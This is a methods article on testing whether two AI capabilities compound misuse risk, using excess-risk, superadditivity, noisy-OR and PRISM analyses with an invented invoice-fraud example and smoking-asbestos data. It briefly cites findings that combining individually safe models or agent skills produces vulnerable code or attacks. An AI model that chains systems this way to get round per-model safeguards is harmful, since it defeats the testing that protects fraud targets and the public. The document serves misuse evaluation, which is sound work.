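# Testing whether two AI capabilities compound misuse risk: excess-risk tests and the noisy-OR model

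## Two AI capabilities, four groups: the background

Misuse risk is the chance that someone will use an AI system to do deliberate harm, such as defrauding a company or breaking into a network. Developers and governments estimate it partly by testing AI systems before release, usually one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, describes harmful-capability evaluations as checks on whether a model or system has dangerous knowledge or skills, and notes that highly consequential release decisions rest partly on the results. But people who mean harm can use several systems. A fraudster can draft letters with one program and imitate a voice with another. Two capabilities compound if together they add more risk than a tester would expect from measuring each one separately.

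*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that joining AI agents to specialised biology software may create capabilities that are hard to detect when each is tested alone, and calls for testing them together. Outside biology, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that one pair of language models produced deliberately vulnerable code 43% of the time when used together, while each model alone did so about 3% of the time or less. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports attack rates near zero for single add-on skills in AI agents and above 90% for a pair of skills in one model, though the pair made hardly any difference in some other models.

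A jump from 3% to 43% needs little analysis. Most real cases will probably be less clear, because each capability does some harm by itself and some attackers succeed without AI. The combined figure is then somewhat higher than the separate ones. Whether this is evidence that the capabilities compound risk depends on what the combined figure would have been if they acted independently.

### Uplift and the four cells

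Uplift is the change that access to an AI capability causes in a person's chance of achieving an outcome. Skilled people may adopt AI tools sooner than unskilled people, so some of the success seen among AI users may be due to skill. Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute links uplift studies to the help AI might give bad actors in causing real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean changes between model versions. The paper is about randomised trials, which assign AI access at random so that the groups are otherwise the same on average.

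Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. This ratio is easy to understand, but it ignores absolute differences. A thief whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% gets the same score, 5, as one whose chance rises from 10% to 50%. If the person could do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning sign of a new capability. Their recommended experiment compares people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. This design can test whether a person and a model do better together than apart, but it has no condition for a second AI capability.

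Two AI capabilities, factor A and factor B, can each be present or absent, which divides people into four groups. R00 is the risk of harm with neither factor, R10 with A only, R01 with B only, and R11 with both.

Suppose thieves want companies to pay a false invoice. Factor A is a program that writes fluent business letters in a language the thief doesn't speak. Factor B is a program that imitates a voice on the phone. There are 1,000 thieves in each cell, each thief tries one company, and a lottery decides who gets which program. All the figures are invented.

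| Share of thieves who succeed (invented figures) | Without B (voice) | With B (voice) |
|---|---|---|
| Without A (letters) | R00 = 0.02 | R01 = 0.08 |
| With A (letters) | R10 = 0.06 | R11 = 0.16 |

### More than the sum, less than the product

With both programs, 160 thieves in 1,000 succeed. One way to judge whether that is more than expected is to add the programs' separate effects. Twenty thieves succeed with no AI, the letter program alone adds 40, and the voice program alone adds 60, for a total of 120. Since 160 is more than 120, the programs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

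We can also multiply the two effects. The letter program triples the risk and the voice program quadruples it, so we would expect both together to raise it twelvefold, to 240 in 1,000. The actual rise is eightfold, to 160 in 1,000. By this method the two programs do less together than expected, even though both calculations use the same data on the thieves.

*A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol's guide for epidemiologists, works through several such tables. In one, the four risks are 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10. There is no interaction on the additive scale, because the two separate excess risks (0.03 and 0.05) sum to the combined one (0.08), but on the multiplicative scale the combined effect is well below the product of the separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if both factors affect the outcome, there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales.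 Readers who are told only that two capabilities "interact" therefore learn little more than that each has some effect.

Regression has the same problem. An analyst can fit a statistical model and check whether it needs a product term for A and B, but the answer depends on the scale chosen for the outcome. This is why Berzuini and Dawid (2018), in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, look for a definition that refers to how the causes produce the outcome. They call this kind of dependence mechanistic interaction, to distinguish it from a product term in a regression.

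### Sufficient causes

Epidemiologists had this argument in the 1970s, mostly about diseases with two known causes. Pearce and Greenland (2023) trace the debate in *On causal and preventive interdependence* and single out, among others, a 1976 paper by Kenneth Rothman that introduced the idea of a sufficient cause. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, add that the set must be minimal, with no unnecessary conditions. They give the example of a light switch, which people say turns on the light, although this also takes power, sound wiring and a working bulb. All four are parts of one sufficient cause.

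An outcome usually has several sufficient causes, and in the invoice fraud they correspond to different kinds of clerk:

- One clerk pays any invoice that comes with a well-written letter. The thief needs A.
- Another ignores letters but obeys the director's voice on the telephone. The thief needs B.
- A more careful clerk pays only if a convincing letter arrives and a familiar voice then confirms it. The thief needs both.

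Other clerks pay anything, and they account for the background risk. Two factors act jointly if at least one sufficient cause needs both, which here means that at least one clerk is careful. This definition doesn't require choosing between adding and multiplying risks.

If these were the only kinds of clerk, the table would split into four groups: 20 companies pay regardless, 40 pay because of the letter, 60 pay because of the call, and the remaining 40 pay only when the two are combined. But there may also be clerks who would fall for either program alone. Pearce and Greenland show how such people affect the numbers, using a group of just two. In clerk terms, suppose one pays if he gets the letter or the call, and the other pays only if she gets both. One of them pays with A alone, one pays with B alone, and two pay with both programs. The effects add up exactly, as they would if one clerk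 responded only to letters and the other only to calls, yet one of these clerks can be fooled only by the combination. So figures that add up are not evidence that joint action is absent. Likewise, the excess of 40 in the invented table is only a minimum, because if some clerks would fall for either program, more than 40 must have needed both.

Joint action in this sense need not be simultaneous. Rothman and Greenland describe a man whose old head injury has left him unsteady and who, years later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice acted together to cause the fracture, and a letter in March and a telephone call in June can act together in the same way.

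### Noisy-OR

In the sufficient-cause account, the conditions determine whether the clerk pays. Often it is more natural to use probabilities, as the noisy-OR model does. Usually credited to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his work of the 1980s, it gives each factor its own independent chance of producing the outcome. The name comes from logic, where a plain OR means the outcome happens whenever A or B is present. In the noisy version, a cause can be present and still fail. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) describes such a cause as "inhibited", which happens with some fixed probability. The outcome is avoided only if every cause that is present fails, and because the causes act independently, their chances of failure multiply. If A works 10% of the time and B 20%, and nothing else can produce the outcome, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the combined risk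 is 28%. This is less than the sum of 30% because in 2% of cases both would have worked, and the harm can only happen once.

Toxicologists have long known the same rule as independent action or Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* (Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif, 2017) states it as multiplying the fractions that each drug leaves unaffected.

Berzuini and Dawid illustrate noisy-OR with a bowling game. Two players each bowl at their own pin, and the outcome is a success if at least one pin falls. A bigger ball never makes a player worse. Noisy-OR holds if the size of one player's ball doesn't affect how well the other bowls, because the chance that both pins stay up is then the first player's chance of missing times the second's. If a bigger ball for one player makes a bigger ball more useful to the other, the players are no longer independent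 and there is mechanistic interaction between them.

In the noisy-OR model, a factor's effect is the proportion by which it reduces the chance that no harm occurs, and that proportion is the same whether or not the other factor is present. In the invented fraud figures, the letter program alone cuts the thieves' failure rate from 0.98 to 0.94, or to 96% of its original value. Among thieves who already have the voice program, it cuts the failure rate from 0.92 to 0.84, or to 91%. The reduction is proportionally larger for thieves who have the voice program, so the noisy-OR model doesn't fit.

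Real outcomes also have a background risk, R00, and the "leaky" form of the model allows for it. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper that dates from 1987, gives a general formula for any number of causes. For two it becomes:

R11 = 1 − (1 − R10)(1 − R01) / (1 − R00)

The formula divides by 1 − R00 because the background causes act in both single-factor cells. The failure rate with A only, 1 − R10, includes the chance that the background causes didn't produce the harm, and so does the failure rate with B only. Multiplying the two rates counts that chance twice, and dividing by 1 − R00 removes the extra count.

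Suppose, again with invented figures, that the background risk is 0.05 and each capability alone raises it to 0.10. The product of the two failure rates is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Dividing by 0.95 gives about 0.853, so R11 should be about 0.147 if the capabilities work independently. Adding the two increases to the background risk gives 0.15. Leaving out the division gives 0.19, and anyone who compared the observed risk with that figure could miss much of the compounding.

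Henrion wanted the formula for a program to diagnose diseased apple trees. He needed an expert's estimate of the chance of late-season growth under every combination of three causes, which takes eight numbers, or four with leaky noisy-OR. The expert had put the chance at 0.6 for one cause alone, 0.8 for another alone and 0.9 for the two together, with a background of 0.1. From the two single-cause estimates and the background, the formula gives 0.91 for the pair. Henrion assumed independence for convenience and it turned out to be close enough, whereas in the study of misuse independence is the hypothesis being tested.

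### Why it matters whether capabilities compound

The question matters in practice when someone takes one capability away. Of the thieves who have both programs, 160 succeed. Without the letter program, they would be in the position of the voice-only group, where 80 succeed, so withdrawing it prevents 80 frauds. Tested by itself, the letter program adds only 40. Withdrawing the voice program prevents 100 frauds, although it adds only 60 by itself.

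Those two figures add up to 180, which is more frauds than there were, because removing either program protects the careful clerks, so they count under both. Rothman and Greenland make the same point with hypothetical cancer rates. Among people who smoke and drink, they attribute 75% of cases to smoking and 67% to alcohol. These percentages correctly add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both. The shares of harm attributable to each AI developer may therefore not sum to 100% either.

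A solo test can therefore also go out of date even if the system tested doesn't change. Rothman and Greenland observe that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the causes it acts with. The letter program adds about 40 frauds per 1,000 users when hardly any thief has a voice program, and 80 when every thief has one.

The additive scale is the one to use for decisions like these. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug in short supply, where the group with the larger ratio of benefit can be the group in which fewer people are cured. The same is true of the thieves. Suppose a company can cut off only 100 users from its letter program. The program triples the risk among thieves with no voice program and only doubles it among thieves who have one, so a company going by the ratios would cut off thieves without a voice program. That would prevent 4 frauds, while cutting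 off 100 thieves who have the voice program would prevent 8.

### The two tests

The extra harm that a control prevents, over and above the capability's solo effect, is (R11 − R01) − (R10 − R00). Rearranged, this is the left-hand side of the superadditivity test:

R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 > 0

If the inequality holds, the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, and under suitable assumptions the two factors cannot have acted independently. The most important assumption is that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. A voice program so poor that it made some clerks suspicious would violate this assumption.

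The excess-risk test leaves out the background term:

R11 − R10 − R01 > 0

This test is stricter because the combined risk must exceed the sum of the two single-factor risks, each of which includes the background risk. But an analyst can use it without knowing beforehand whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

On the invented fraud figures, the superadditivity test gives 0.04 and the excess-risk test gives 0.02. If only 130 of the 1,000 thieves with both programs had succeeded, the results would have been 0.01 and −0.01, and the case for joint action would have rested entirely on the assumption that neither program ever prevents a fraud that would otherwise have succeeded. The noisy-OR example, with its combined risk of 0.147, fails both tests, as it should.

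The excess-risk test also needs no figure for R00, which helps because people who succeed without any AI may be the hardest group to count. Berzuini and Dawid note that, under certain assumptions, both tests can work at least approximately on retrospective data, which investigators gather by starting from past events and looking back at what preceded them. Most records of fraud and break-ins come from this kind of investigation.

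## What the excess-risk and superadditivity tests prove

Both tests draw a conclusion about individual targets from four averages. In the invented fraud table, each thief tries one company under one condition, so nobody knows what would have happened at that company under the other three. The proofs show which averages are possible if there is no company that a thief needs both programs to defraud. If the observed averages are not among them, at least one such company exists.

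### Response types

Suppose the clerk at each company would give a fixed answer in each of the four conditions, 1 for paying the invoice and 0 for refusing. These four answers are the company's response type, and there are 16 possible types. A thief needs both programs at a company if its clerk would pay a thief who had both but refuse one who had only the letters or only the voice.

Several sets of sufficient causes can fit the same answers. If a company pays on any good letter, an analyst can describe it with the single cause "letter" or with the two causes "letter and call" and "letter and no call". So A and B appearing together in some description means little. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, look for cases where every description that fits has a cause containing both A and B. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012)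 prove in *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures* that, with two factors, this happens exactly when somebody needs both. They also extend the theory to any number of factors.

The proof of the excess-risk test is short. Take a company that doesn't need both programs. If it pays a thief who has both, it would also have paid a thief who had one of them alone, so its answer to both (1) is no more than the sum of its answers to each (1 or 2). If it refuses a thief who has both, its answer is 0, and the sum can't be lower than that. So if no company needs both, the inequality holds at every company and must also hold on average:

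R11 ≤ R10 + R01

When R11 is greater than R10 + R01, at least one company must need both programs. This holds even if either program deters some clerks, a possibility excluded in earlier versions of the test.

The share of companies that need both is at least as large as the excess, because each of those companies adds 1 to the total of R11 − R10 − R01 and every other company adds 0 or less. In the invented figures the excess is 0.02, so at least 20 companies in 1,000 need both.

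The companies counted as needing both programs include an odd type whose clerk pays a plain invoice, balks at a polished letter or a telephone call alone, and pays when both arrive. VanderWeele and Richardson require a larger gap, R11 − R10 − R01 − R00 > 0, to show that some company pays only when both programs are used, unless they can assume that at least one program never deters a company from paying. The invented figures give exactly zero, so they fail this stricter test.

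All of this assumes that the four groups of companies are alike apart from the programs, as they would be if a lottery had assigned the programs. Without a lottery, VanderWeele and Richardson require investigators to measure enough other variables that people with the same values of those variables are comparable, and to apply the inequality within a group of such people.

The proofs also concern true risks, which a study can only estimate. With 1,000 thieves in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the invented excess of 0.02 is about ±0.032, so the true excess could be zero or negative. The superadditivity result of 0.04 has a margin of about ±0.033, so its 95% interval barely excludes zero. To distinguish an observed excess of 0.02 from zero, a study would need roughly 2,500 thieves in each of the three cells the excess-risk test uses.

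### What monotonicity adds

The superadditivity test's main assumption is monotonicity, which means that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. Under monotonicity, a company that pays when neither program is used will pay in every condition, and one that pays when only one program is used will also pay when both are. Only six of the 16 response types satisfy this assumption. The last two columns show what a company of each type contributes to the two tests.

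| Type of company | Neither | A only | B only | Both | R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 | R11 − R10 − R01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Needs A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either will do | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all companies, the superadditivity column becomes an identity:

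R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = (share that needs both) − (share for which either will do)

A positive result therefore proves that some companies need both. The excess-risk test also subtracts the companies that pay anyway.

In the invented fraud figures, between 40 and 80 companies pay only if the thief has both programs. The maximum is 80 because this number can't include companies that would pay a thief with only the voice program, and subtracting the 80 that pay in the voice-only group from the 160 that pay in the combined group leaves 80. The exact number depends on how many companies would fall for either program alone.

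A zero or negative contrast does not show whether any companies pay only when both programs are used. Suppose, with invented figures, that no companies pay without AI, 30% pay with either program alone and 50% pay with both, so the contrast is −0.1. Perhaps 10% of companies would fall for either program, 20% only for letters and 20% only for calls, so that none needs both. Or the same 30% might fall for either letters or calls, while another 20% pay only when both are used. Even a perfect experiment would produce identical data for these two populations.

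A better test can't solve this. VanderWeele and Richardson state that if a population has no companies needing both, the only restriction on the data is the excess-risk inequality, R11 ≤ R10 + R01. Any four risks that satisfy it could therefore come from such a population. Under monotonicity, they checked by computer that the corresponding inequalities are the only restrictions for up to four factors, and they conjecture that this holds for more.

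Monotonicity is a strong assumption because it has to hold for every individual. A randomised trial can show that the voice program raises the average success rate, but not that it never alerts a clerk who would otherwise have paid. A few exceptions can change the conclusion. In the variant of the fraud example where only 130 thieves in the combined group succeed, the superadditivity contrast is 0.01. This could happen if 10 companies in every 1,000 would pay a plain invoice or one with a good letter, but would become suspicious of an unexpected call unless a letter had come first. If another 10 pay in every condition, 40 need A and 70 need B, the companies would produce the four observed risks (0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.13), even though none of them needs both programs.

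The requirements become much stricter with three capabilities. Without monotonicity, the risk with all three must exceed the sum of the risks with each pair. If every pair succeeds 40% of the time, that sum is 120%, so no result could pass. Under monotonicity, investigators may subtract two of the three single-capability risks from the sum, which lowers the threshold. Even then, VanderWeele and Richardson note that a positive three-way product term in a regression is not sufficient.

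An outcome can require both factors even if they don't physically interact. VanderWeele and Richardson describe two proteins that each suppress a trait, and two gene variants that each stop the production of a different one of these proteins. The trait appears only in people with both variants, although each variant affects only its own protein. Similarly, a letter program might get past a company's mail filter and a voice program past its telephone check, with no contact between the two programs. The distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to withdraw one program, since withdrawing either one restores a safeguard.

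The test result also depends on how the outcome is defined. *Sufficient Cause Interactions for Categorical and Ordinal Outcomes* (Zaidi and VanderWeele, 2021) extends the tests to outcomes with several grades, such as no, partial and full resistance to an HIV drug. It applies the inequalities separately to "at least partial" and "full" resistance, because one mutation might be enough for partial resistance while full resistance takes two. A fraud study could likewise find that either program alone is enough to get a reply from the clerk, but that getting the money takes both.

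### The same tests under noisy-OR

A real clerk's answer can vary, so the same person may pay on a busy Friday and refuse on a quiet Monday. Similarly, each program in the noisy-OR model has some chance of working. The superadditivity test is still valid when answers vary, but for a different reason.

Write S for the chance that no harm occurs, so that S11 = 1 − R11 and so on. The leaky noisy-OR model gives S11 = S10 × S01 / S00. In these terms the superadditivity contrast is S10 + S01 − S11 − S00. Substituting the noisy-OR value of S11 and collecting terms gives −(S00 − S10)(S00 − S01) / S00, which is the same as:

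−(R10 − R00)(R01 − R00) / (1 − R00)

If each factor raises the risk, both brackets are positive and the whole expression is negative. If one factor has no effect, the expression is zero. A positive contrast therefore shows that factors that raise the risk aren't independent in the noisy-OR sense.

The contrast is below zero under independence, so both tests miss some real departures from independence. In the invented fraud table, noisy-OR predicts a combined risk of about 0.1176, while superadditivity starts at 0.12 and excess risk at 0.14. A combined risk of 0.119 would exceed the prediction under independence but fail both tests. The range the superadditivity test misses is tiny here, between two and three frauds per 1,000, because it is the product of two small effects.

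The gap between the noisy-OR prediction and the superadditivity threshold is much larger when success is common, as it often is in laboratory tests. For example, if the risk is 0.10 with neither capability, 0.50 with A alone and 0.60 with B alone, noisy-OR predicts a combined risk of 0.78. To pass the superadditivity test, the combined risk would have to exceed 1.00, which is impossible. An evaluator who wants to use the superadditivity test should choose tasks hard enough that attempts with only one capability usually fail.

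### Targets open to only one capability

Comparing R11 with the noisy-OR figure to make use of that range can mislead, because targets differ. Suppose half of all companies pay anyone who sends a good letter but ignore phone calls, while the other half pay anyone who calls in a familiar voice but ignore letters. No company pays without AI. Then R10 and R01 are both 0.5, and R11 is 1 rather than the 0.75 that noisy-OR predicts, because a thief with both programs can fool every company.

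In this example, fooling a company never takes both programs, and neither program makes the other more effective at any company. The extra 0.25 appears because the companies that resist letters are the ones that fall for calls. The superadditivity contrast is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so it gives no false alarm.

The opposite pattern makes the programs appear to interfere with each other when the second is merely redundant. If half the companies fall for either program and the rest fall for neither, all three AI groups have a risk of 0.5, below the 0.75 that the noisy-OR model predicts.

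The contrast only adds and subtracts probabilities, so if it is zero or less at each kind of company, it is also zero or less for the mix of companies. The noisy-OR formula multiplies probabilities, so it can hold exactly at every kind of company and still fail for the mix.

### Berzuini and Dawid's theorem

Berzuini and Dawid build this point into their definition of mechanistic interaction, which is always relative to a chosen context. The context, W, is a set of other variables that may affect the outcome, such as the kind of company. Part of it, C, is recorded in the data, and the rest, U, may be hidden. Let S(a, b) be the chance of no harm in a given context if somebody sets A to a and B to b. The factors interact mechanistically if, in at least one context:

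S(1, 1) × S(0, 0) < S(1, 0) × S(0, 1)

Synergy here means that A reduces the chance of a harmless outcome by a larger proportion when someone also has B. The null hypothesis is that this never happens. It includes exact noisy-OR and cases where one factor weakens the other, because the test is meant to detect only synergy.

Whether there is interaction can depend on the choice of context. If the context includes the kind of company, the split-target example has no interaction, because both sides of the inequality are zero at every company. If the context is empty, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, so there is interaction by the same definition. Berzuini and Dawid accept this and ask investigators to choose a level of detail that suits the question. If the context is detailed enough to determine each company's answer, mechanistic interaction means that some company needs both,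 as in the sufficient-cause account.

Superadditivity within a group sharing the same C provably implies mechanistic interaction under these conditions. The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", Y is the outcome, and σ indicates whether someone set A and B deliberately or they arose on their own.

- Both factors have positive effects: in no context does raising A or B lower the chance of harm.
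- There is no confounding given the context, or Y ⊥⊥ σ | A, B, W. A thief who chose the voice program has the same chance of success as one who received it in a lottery, once the context is the same.
- The hidden part of the context is unrelated to the factors, or U ⊥⊥ (A, B, σ) | C. The four cells must contain the same mix of hidden contexts.
- In every hidden context there is some chance of no harm when both factors are at their low level.
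- A and B are independent of each other, or A ⊥⊥ B | C, σ. This is unnecessary when both are truly binary.

For binary factors, the proof starts from the noisy-OR calculation, which shows that under the null hypothesis the contrast is zero or negative in each hidden context. All four cells have the same mix of contexts, so the contrast in the data is an average of the contrasts in each context and can't be positive either. A positive contrast therefore means that the null hypothesis is false in at least one context. An investigator can conclude this without knowing which context it is or what the hidden variables are.

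The condition on hidden contexts is the hardest to satisfy outside an experiment, because skilled criminals may be more likely to have both tools. Berzuini and Dawid add that, for retrospective data, the outcome must be rare under every combination of the factors.

Independence between A and B matters when "present" covers a range of strengths. Suppose a weak voice program raises a thief's success rate from 0.02 to 0.04, a strong one raises it to 0.12, and a letter program raises it to 0.06. Thieves with the letter program tend to buy the strong voice program, and the others use the weak one. A study that records only whether a thief has a voice program would find risks of 0.02 with neither program, 0.06 with the letter program alone, 0.04 with a voice program alone and, under noisy-OR, about 0.156 with both. Both tests come out positive, at about 0.076 and 0.056, although the two programs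 work independently. Data on AI misuse seem especially prone to this error, since "used an AI model" can mean anything from a free chatbot to the best system on the market.

#### When the direction is unknown

The superadditivity test can raise a false alarm when one factor raises the risk and the other lowers it. Suppose the background risk is 0.10, letters raise it to 0.40, and a clumsy voice program lowers it to 0.05. Noisy-OR then gives a combined risk of about 0.367 and a contrast of about +0.017, even though the factors don't interact. The excess-risk result is about −0.083, so that test gives no false alarm.

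Berzuini and Dawid prove that the excess-risk test remains valid if each factor has a consistent direction, even if that direction is unknown. If R11 exceeds R10 + R01, it exceeds each of them, so adding either factor to the other raised the risk. Since neither factor changes direction, both must be harmful. A positive excess also implies a positive superadditivity contrast, so the theorem applies.

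For binary factors, the excess-risk test doesn't require a consistent direction either. Dividing by S00 can only lower the noisy-OR prediction for harm, so that prediction is at most R10 + R01 − R10 × R01, which is no more than R10 + R01. A risk above this sum therefore exceeds the noisy-OR prediction whatever direction each factor takes. This makes the excess-risk test the safer choice for a new tool that may make some victims more cautious.

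#### Holding a third variable fixed

Two capabilities may also compound because one of them increases the number of attempts. In another invented example, a letter program makes no single attempt more convincing but lets a thief approach ten companies instead of one. The voice program raises the chance of success per company from 0.2% to 0.8%. The thief's chance of succeeding at least once is 0.2% with neither program, about 2.0% with the letter program, 0.8% with the voice program and about 7.7% with both. The superadditivity contrast is about five percentage points overall but zero per attempt, because the letter program doesn't change the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

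Berzuini and Dawid give a version of their definition for such cases, in which a third variable (here the number of attempts) is set to a fixed value. The per-thief and per-attempt answers can both be right. A bank that wants to know how much money thieves will take should count per thief, while a firm training its clerks may care more about single attempts. Researchers have to state which one they measured.

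A factor can be something that no experimenter can assign. Berzuini and Dawid use the example of an experiment in which the political scientist Ted Brader and colleagues gave white adults a mock newspaper story about the costs of immigration and varied whether the immigrants were Latino or white. The second factor is the reader's age, which can't be assigned, but Berzuini and Dawid argue that one can still ask whether the same person would have reacted differently when younger. An evaluator could treat an attacker's experience or native language in the same way.

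### Ramsahai's weaker definition

*Probabilistic causality and detecting collections of interdependence patterns* (Ramsahai, 2013) uses a less strict definition. Ramsahai starts from the philosophical idea that a cause is an event that raises the probability of an outcome, and builds a theory of sufficient causes that doesn't require determinism. According to Berzuini and Dawid, two binary factors interact under his definition if harm is more likely with both than with either one alone. He also doesn't need to assume that the factors have positive effects.

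Berzuini and Dawid object to Ramsahai's definition using a version of their bowling example in which each player either has a ball or has none. Two throws are more likely than one to knock down at least one pin. Under the definition, the players therefore interact even if they ignore each other, and we can conclude this before collecting any data.

Both definitions agree when outcomes are certain. If a company always pays when both programs are used and never when only one is, payment requires both programs, and either definition counts that as interaction. The definitions differ when outcomes depend on chance, because "more likely with both" is then true of almost any two causes that each have some effect. This objection seems decisive for misuse risk. Meeting Ramsahai's condition shows that a second tool helps someone who has the first, which would be true of most pairs of useful tools,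 but it doesn't show whether the pair does more than independent tools would.

Ramsahai treats the possible sets of risks as a geometric solid with flat faces and derives the testable inequalities from those faces. Despite the disagreement, Zaidi and VanderWeele later adapted this technique to graded outcomes. It gave the same inequalities that they had derived from sufficient causes, and no others.

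### Fixed answers or chances

A related dispute is whether response types exist at all. They require each company to have a definite outcome in each of four conditions, at most one of which ever occurs. In *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction*, Berzuini and Dawid (2013) thought this acceptable only if variables measurable in principle before any treatment fix the outcome. Otherwise, they held, mechanistic interaction "ceases to be meaningful". The heart specialists they consulted were willing to believe that a modest set of measurable conditions could make a heart attack inevitable, but not a person's body weight, which depends on a long interplay of genes, psychology and surroundings.

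A clerk's decision on the telephone seems more like body weight than like a heart attack, so on the 2013 view these tests would not have applied to most fraud. Their later theorem drops the requirement and allows the outcome to remain a matter of chance in every context.

VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, had already reached a similar result by a different method. They give each individual a probability of the outcome in each condition instead of a fixed outcome, and show that the inequalities that establish a sufficient cause interaction in the deterministic theory also establish one in the stochastic theory. Berzuini and Dawid doubt that this covers every case. The stochastic theory assumes that the treatment doesn't affect the random circumstances, and it isn't clear to them what happens when A or B works through an intermediate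 step that is itself random.

The parties disagree about what a positive result means, but they all use the same two inequalities, so an investigator who finds a clear excess can report it without deciding whether clerks are deterministic.

### Lee's PRISM index

Lee (2013), in *Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions*, does propose a different threshold. Lee, an epidemiologist, defines the "peril" of a group as 1 divided by its chance of escaping the outcome. Each group's peril ratio is its peril divided by that of the group with neither factor. His index, PRISM, divides the peril ratio for both factors by the product of the two single-factor ratios, which comes to:

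PRISM = (S10 × S01) / (S11 × S00)

A value of 1 corresponds exactly to the leaky noisy-OR model. Lee interprets any value above 1 as synergy in the sufficient-cause sense, so his test has no range in which it misses synergy. The invented fraud table gives 1.05.

Lee objects that the usual measure, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), depends on how long investigators wait. RERI is the superadditivity contrast divided by R00. If everyone eventually develops the disease, all four risks approach 1 and the contrast approaches 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, however strongly the causes act together. The contrast would also approach 0 for thieves with unlimited time. Lee also proves that PRISM detects every synergy that the corresponding RERI test detects.

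To justify the lower threshold, Lee needs an assumption about how sufficient causes relate to each other. He rejects full independence as too strong, because different sufficient causes may share components and so tend to be completed in the same people. He instead assumes "no redundancy", meaning that in a short enough interval no person has more than one sufficient cause completed. Even if two causes are completed in the same person in the same year, they are rarely completed in the same second.

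The split-target example satisfies this assumption, since each company is vulnerable to only one program and can never be hit by two causes at once. But with S10 = S01 = 0.5, S00 = 1 and S11 = 0, PRISM is infinite, the strongest possible sign of synergy, even though no company needs both programs. PRISM is also wrong earlier, when half of the vulnerable companies in each group have paid. R10 and R01 are then 0.25 and R11 is 0.5, so PRISM is 1.125 while the superadditivity contrast is still zero.

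This happens because the mix of remaining companies changes. When thieves have only letters, the companies that fall for letters drop out, more and more of those remaining are immune, and the rate of payment declines. When thieves have both programs, the two kinds of company drop out equally fast and the rate stays up. Lee's multiplication of perils works only if the remaining companies fall for letters at the same rate whether or not thieves also use calls, and the absence of simultaneous hits doesn't guarantee that.

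PRISM therefore depends on how vulnerability is distributed. If the targets that fall for A also tend to fall for B, as Lee expects of diseases with shared components, the combined risk without joint action would be at or below the noisy-OR figure, so a PRISM above 1 is evidence of joint action. If A and B tend to fool different targets, PRISM can exceed 1 without any joint action. Both patterns are plausible in fraud. Training staff to distrust unusual requests protects a company against both letters and calls. But a company that confirms every written invoice by telephone is hard to fool by letter and perhaps easy to fool with a cloned voice.

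This choice makes little difference when harm is rare, and Lee shows that PRISM and RERI then agree. The two thresholds diverge at high success rates, where PRISM can still be positive even though superadditivity may be arithmetically impossible. An evaluator who uses PRISM at those rates needs separate evidence that the same targets are vulnerable to both capabilities.

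## Smoking and asbestos: the tests on disease data

Epidemiologists often explain interaction with the example of smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. Each exposure raises the risk several times over by itself, and the disease stays uncommon even among people with both. VanderWeele and Knol use these four risks, with smoking as factor A and asbestos as factor B:

| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
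|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | R00 = 0.0011 | R01 = 0.0067 |
| Smoker | R10 = 0.0095 | R11 = 0.0450 |

VanderWeele and Knol credit the figures to Hilt and colleagues' *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway* (1986), a survey of men aged 40 and over. Of the 21,453 men who answered the questionnaire, 3,888 reported working with asbestos, and 1,734 of those were current smokers. However, the lung cancer figures in the survey's abstract are forecasts of about 270 cases over the next ten years, about 110 of them among those 1,734 men. If the four risks are forecasts too, they reflect what the forecasters believed about how smoking and asbestos combine, and a test would only recover that belief. For that reason, it is safer to treat the table as a worked example than as evidence.

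### Far above additive, below multiplicative

The superadditivity test gives:

R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299

The excess-risk test leaves out the last term and gives 0.0288. If the four groups are otherwise alike, at least 288 people in 10,000 would develop lung cancer with both exposures but not with either one alone. If neither exposure ever prevents a lung cancer, the number is between 299 and 355, which is most of the 450 cancers in the group with both exposures.

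The leaky noisy-OR model predicts a much lower combined risk:

1 − (0.9905 × 0.9933) / 0.9989 ≈ 0.0151

Adding the two separate effects to the background risk also gives 0.0151. The two predictions differ by about 5 cases in 100,000, which is too little to matter here. The combined risk in the table is three times as high as either prediction.

Dividing each risk by R00 gives risk ratios of 8.6 for smoking, 6.1 for asbestos and 40.9 for both, so:

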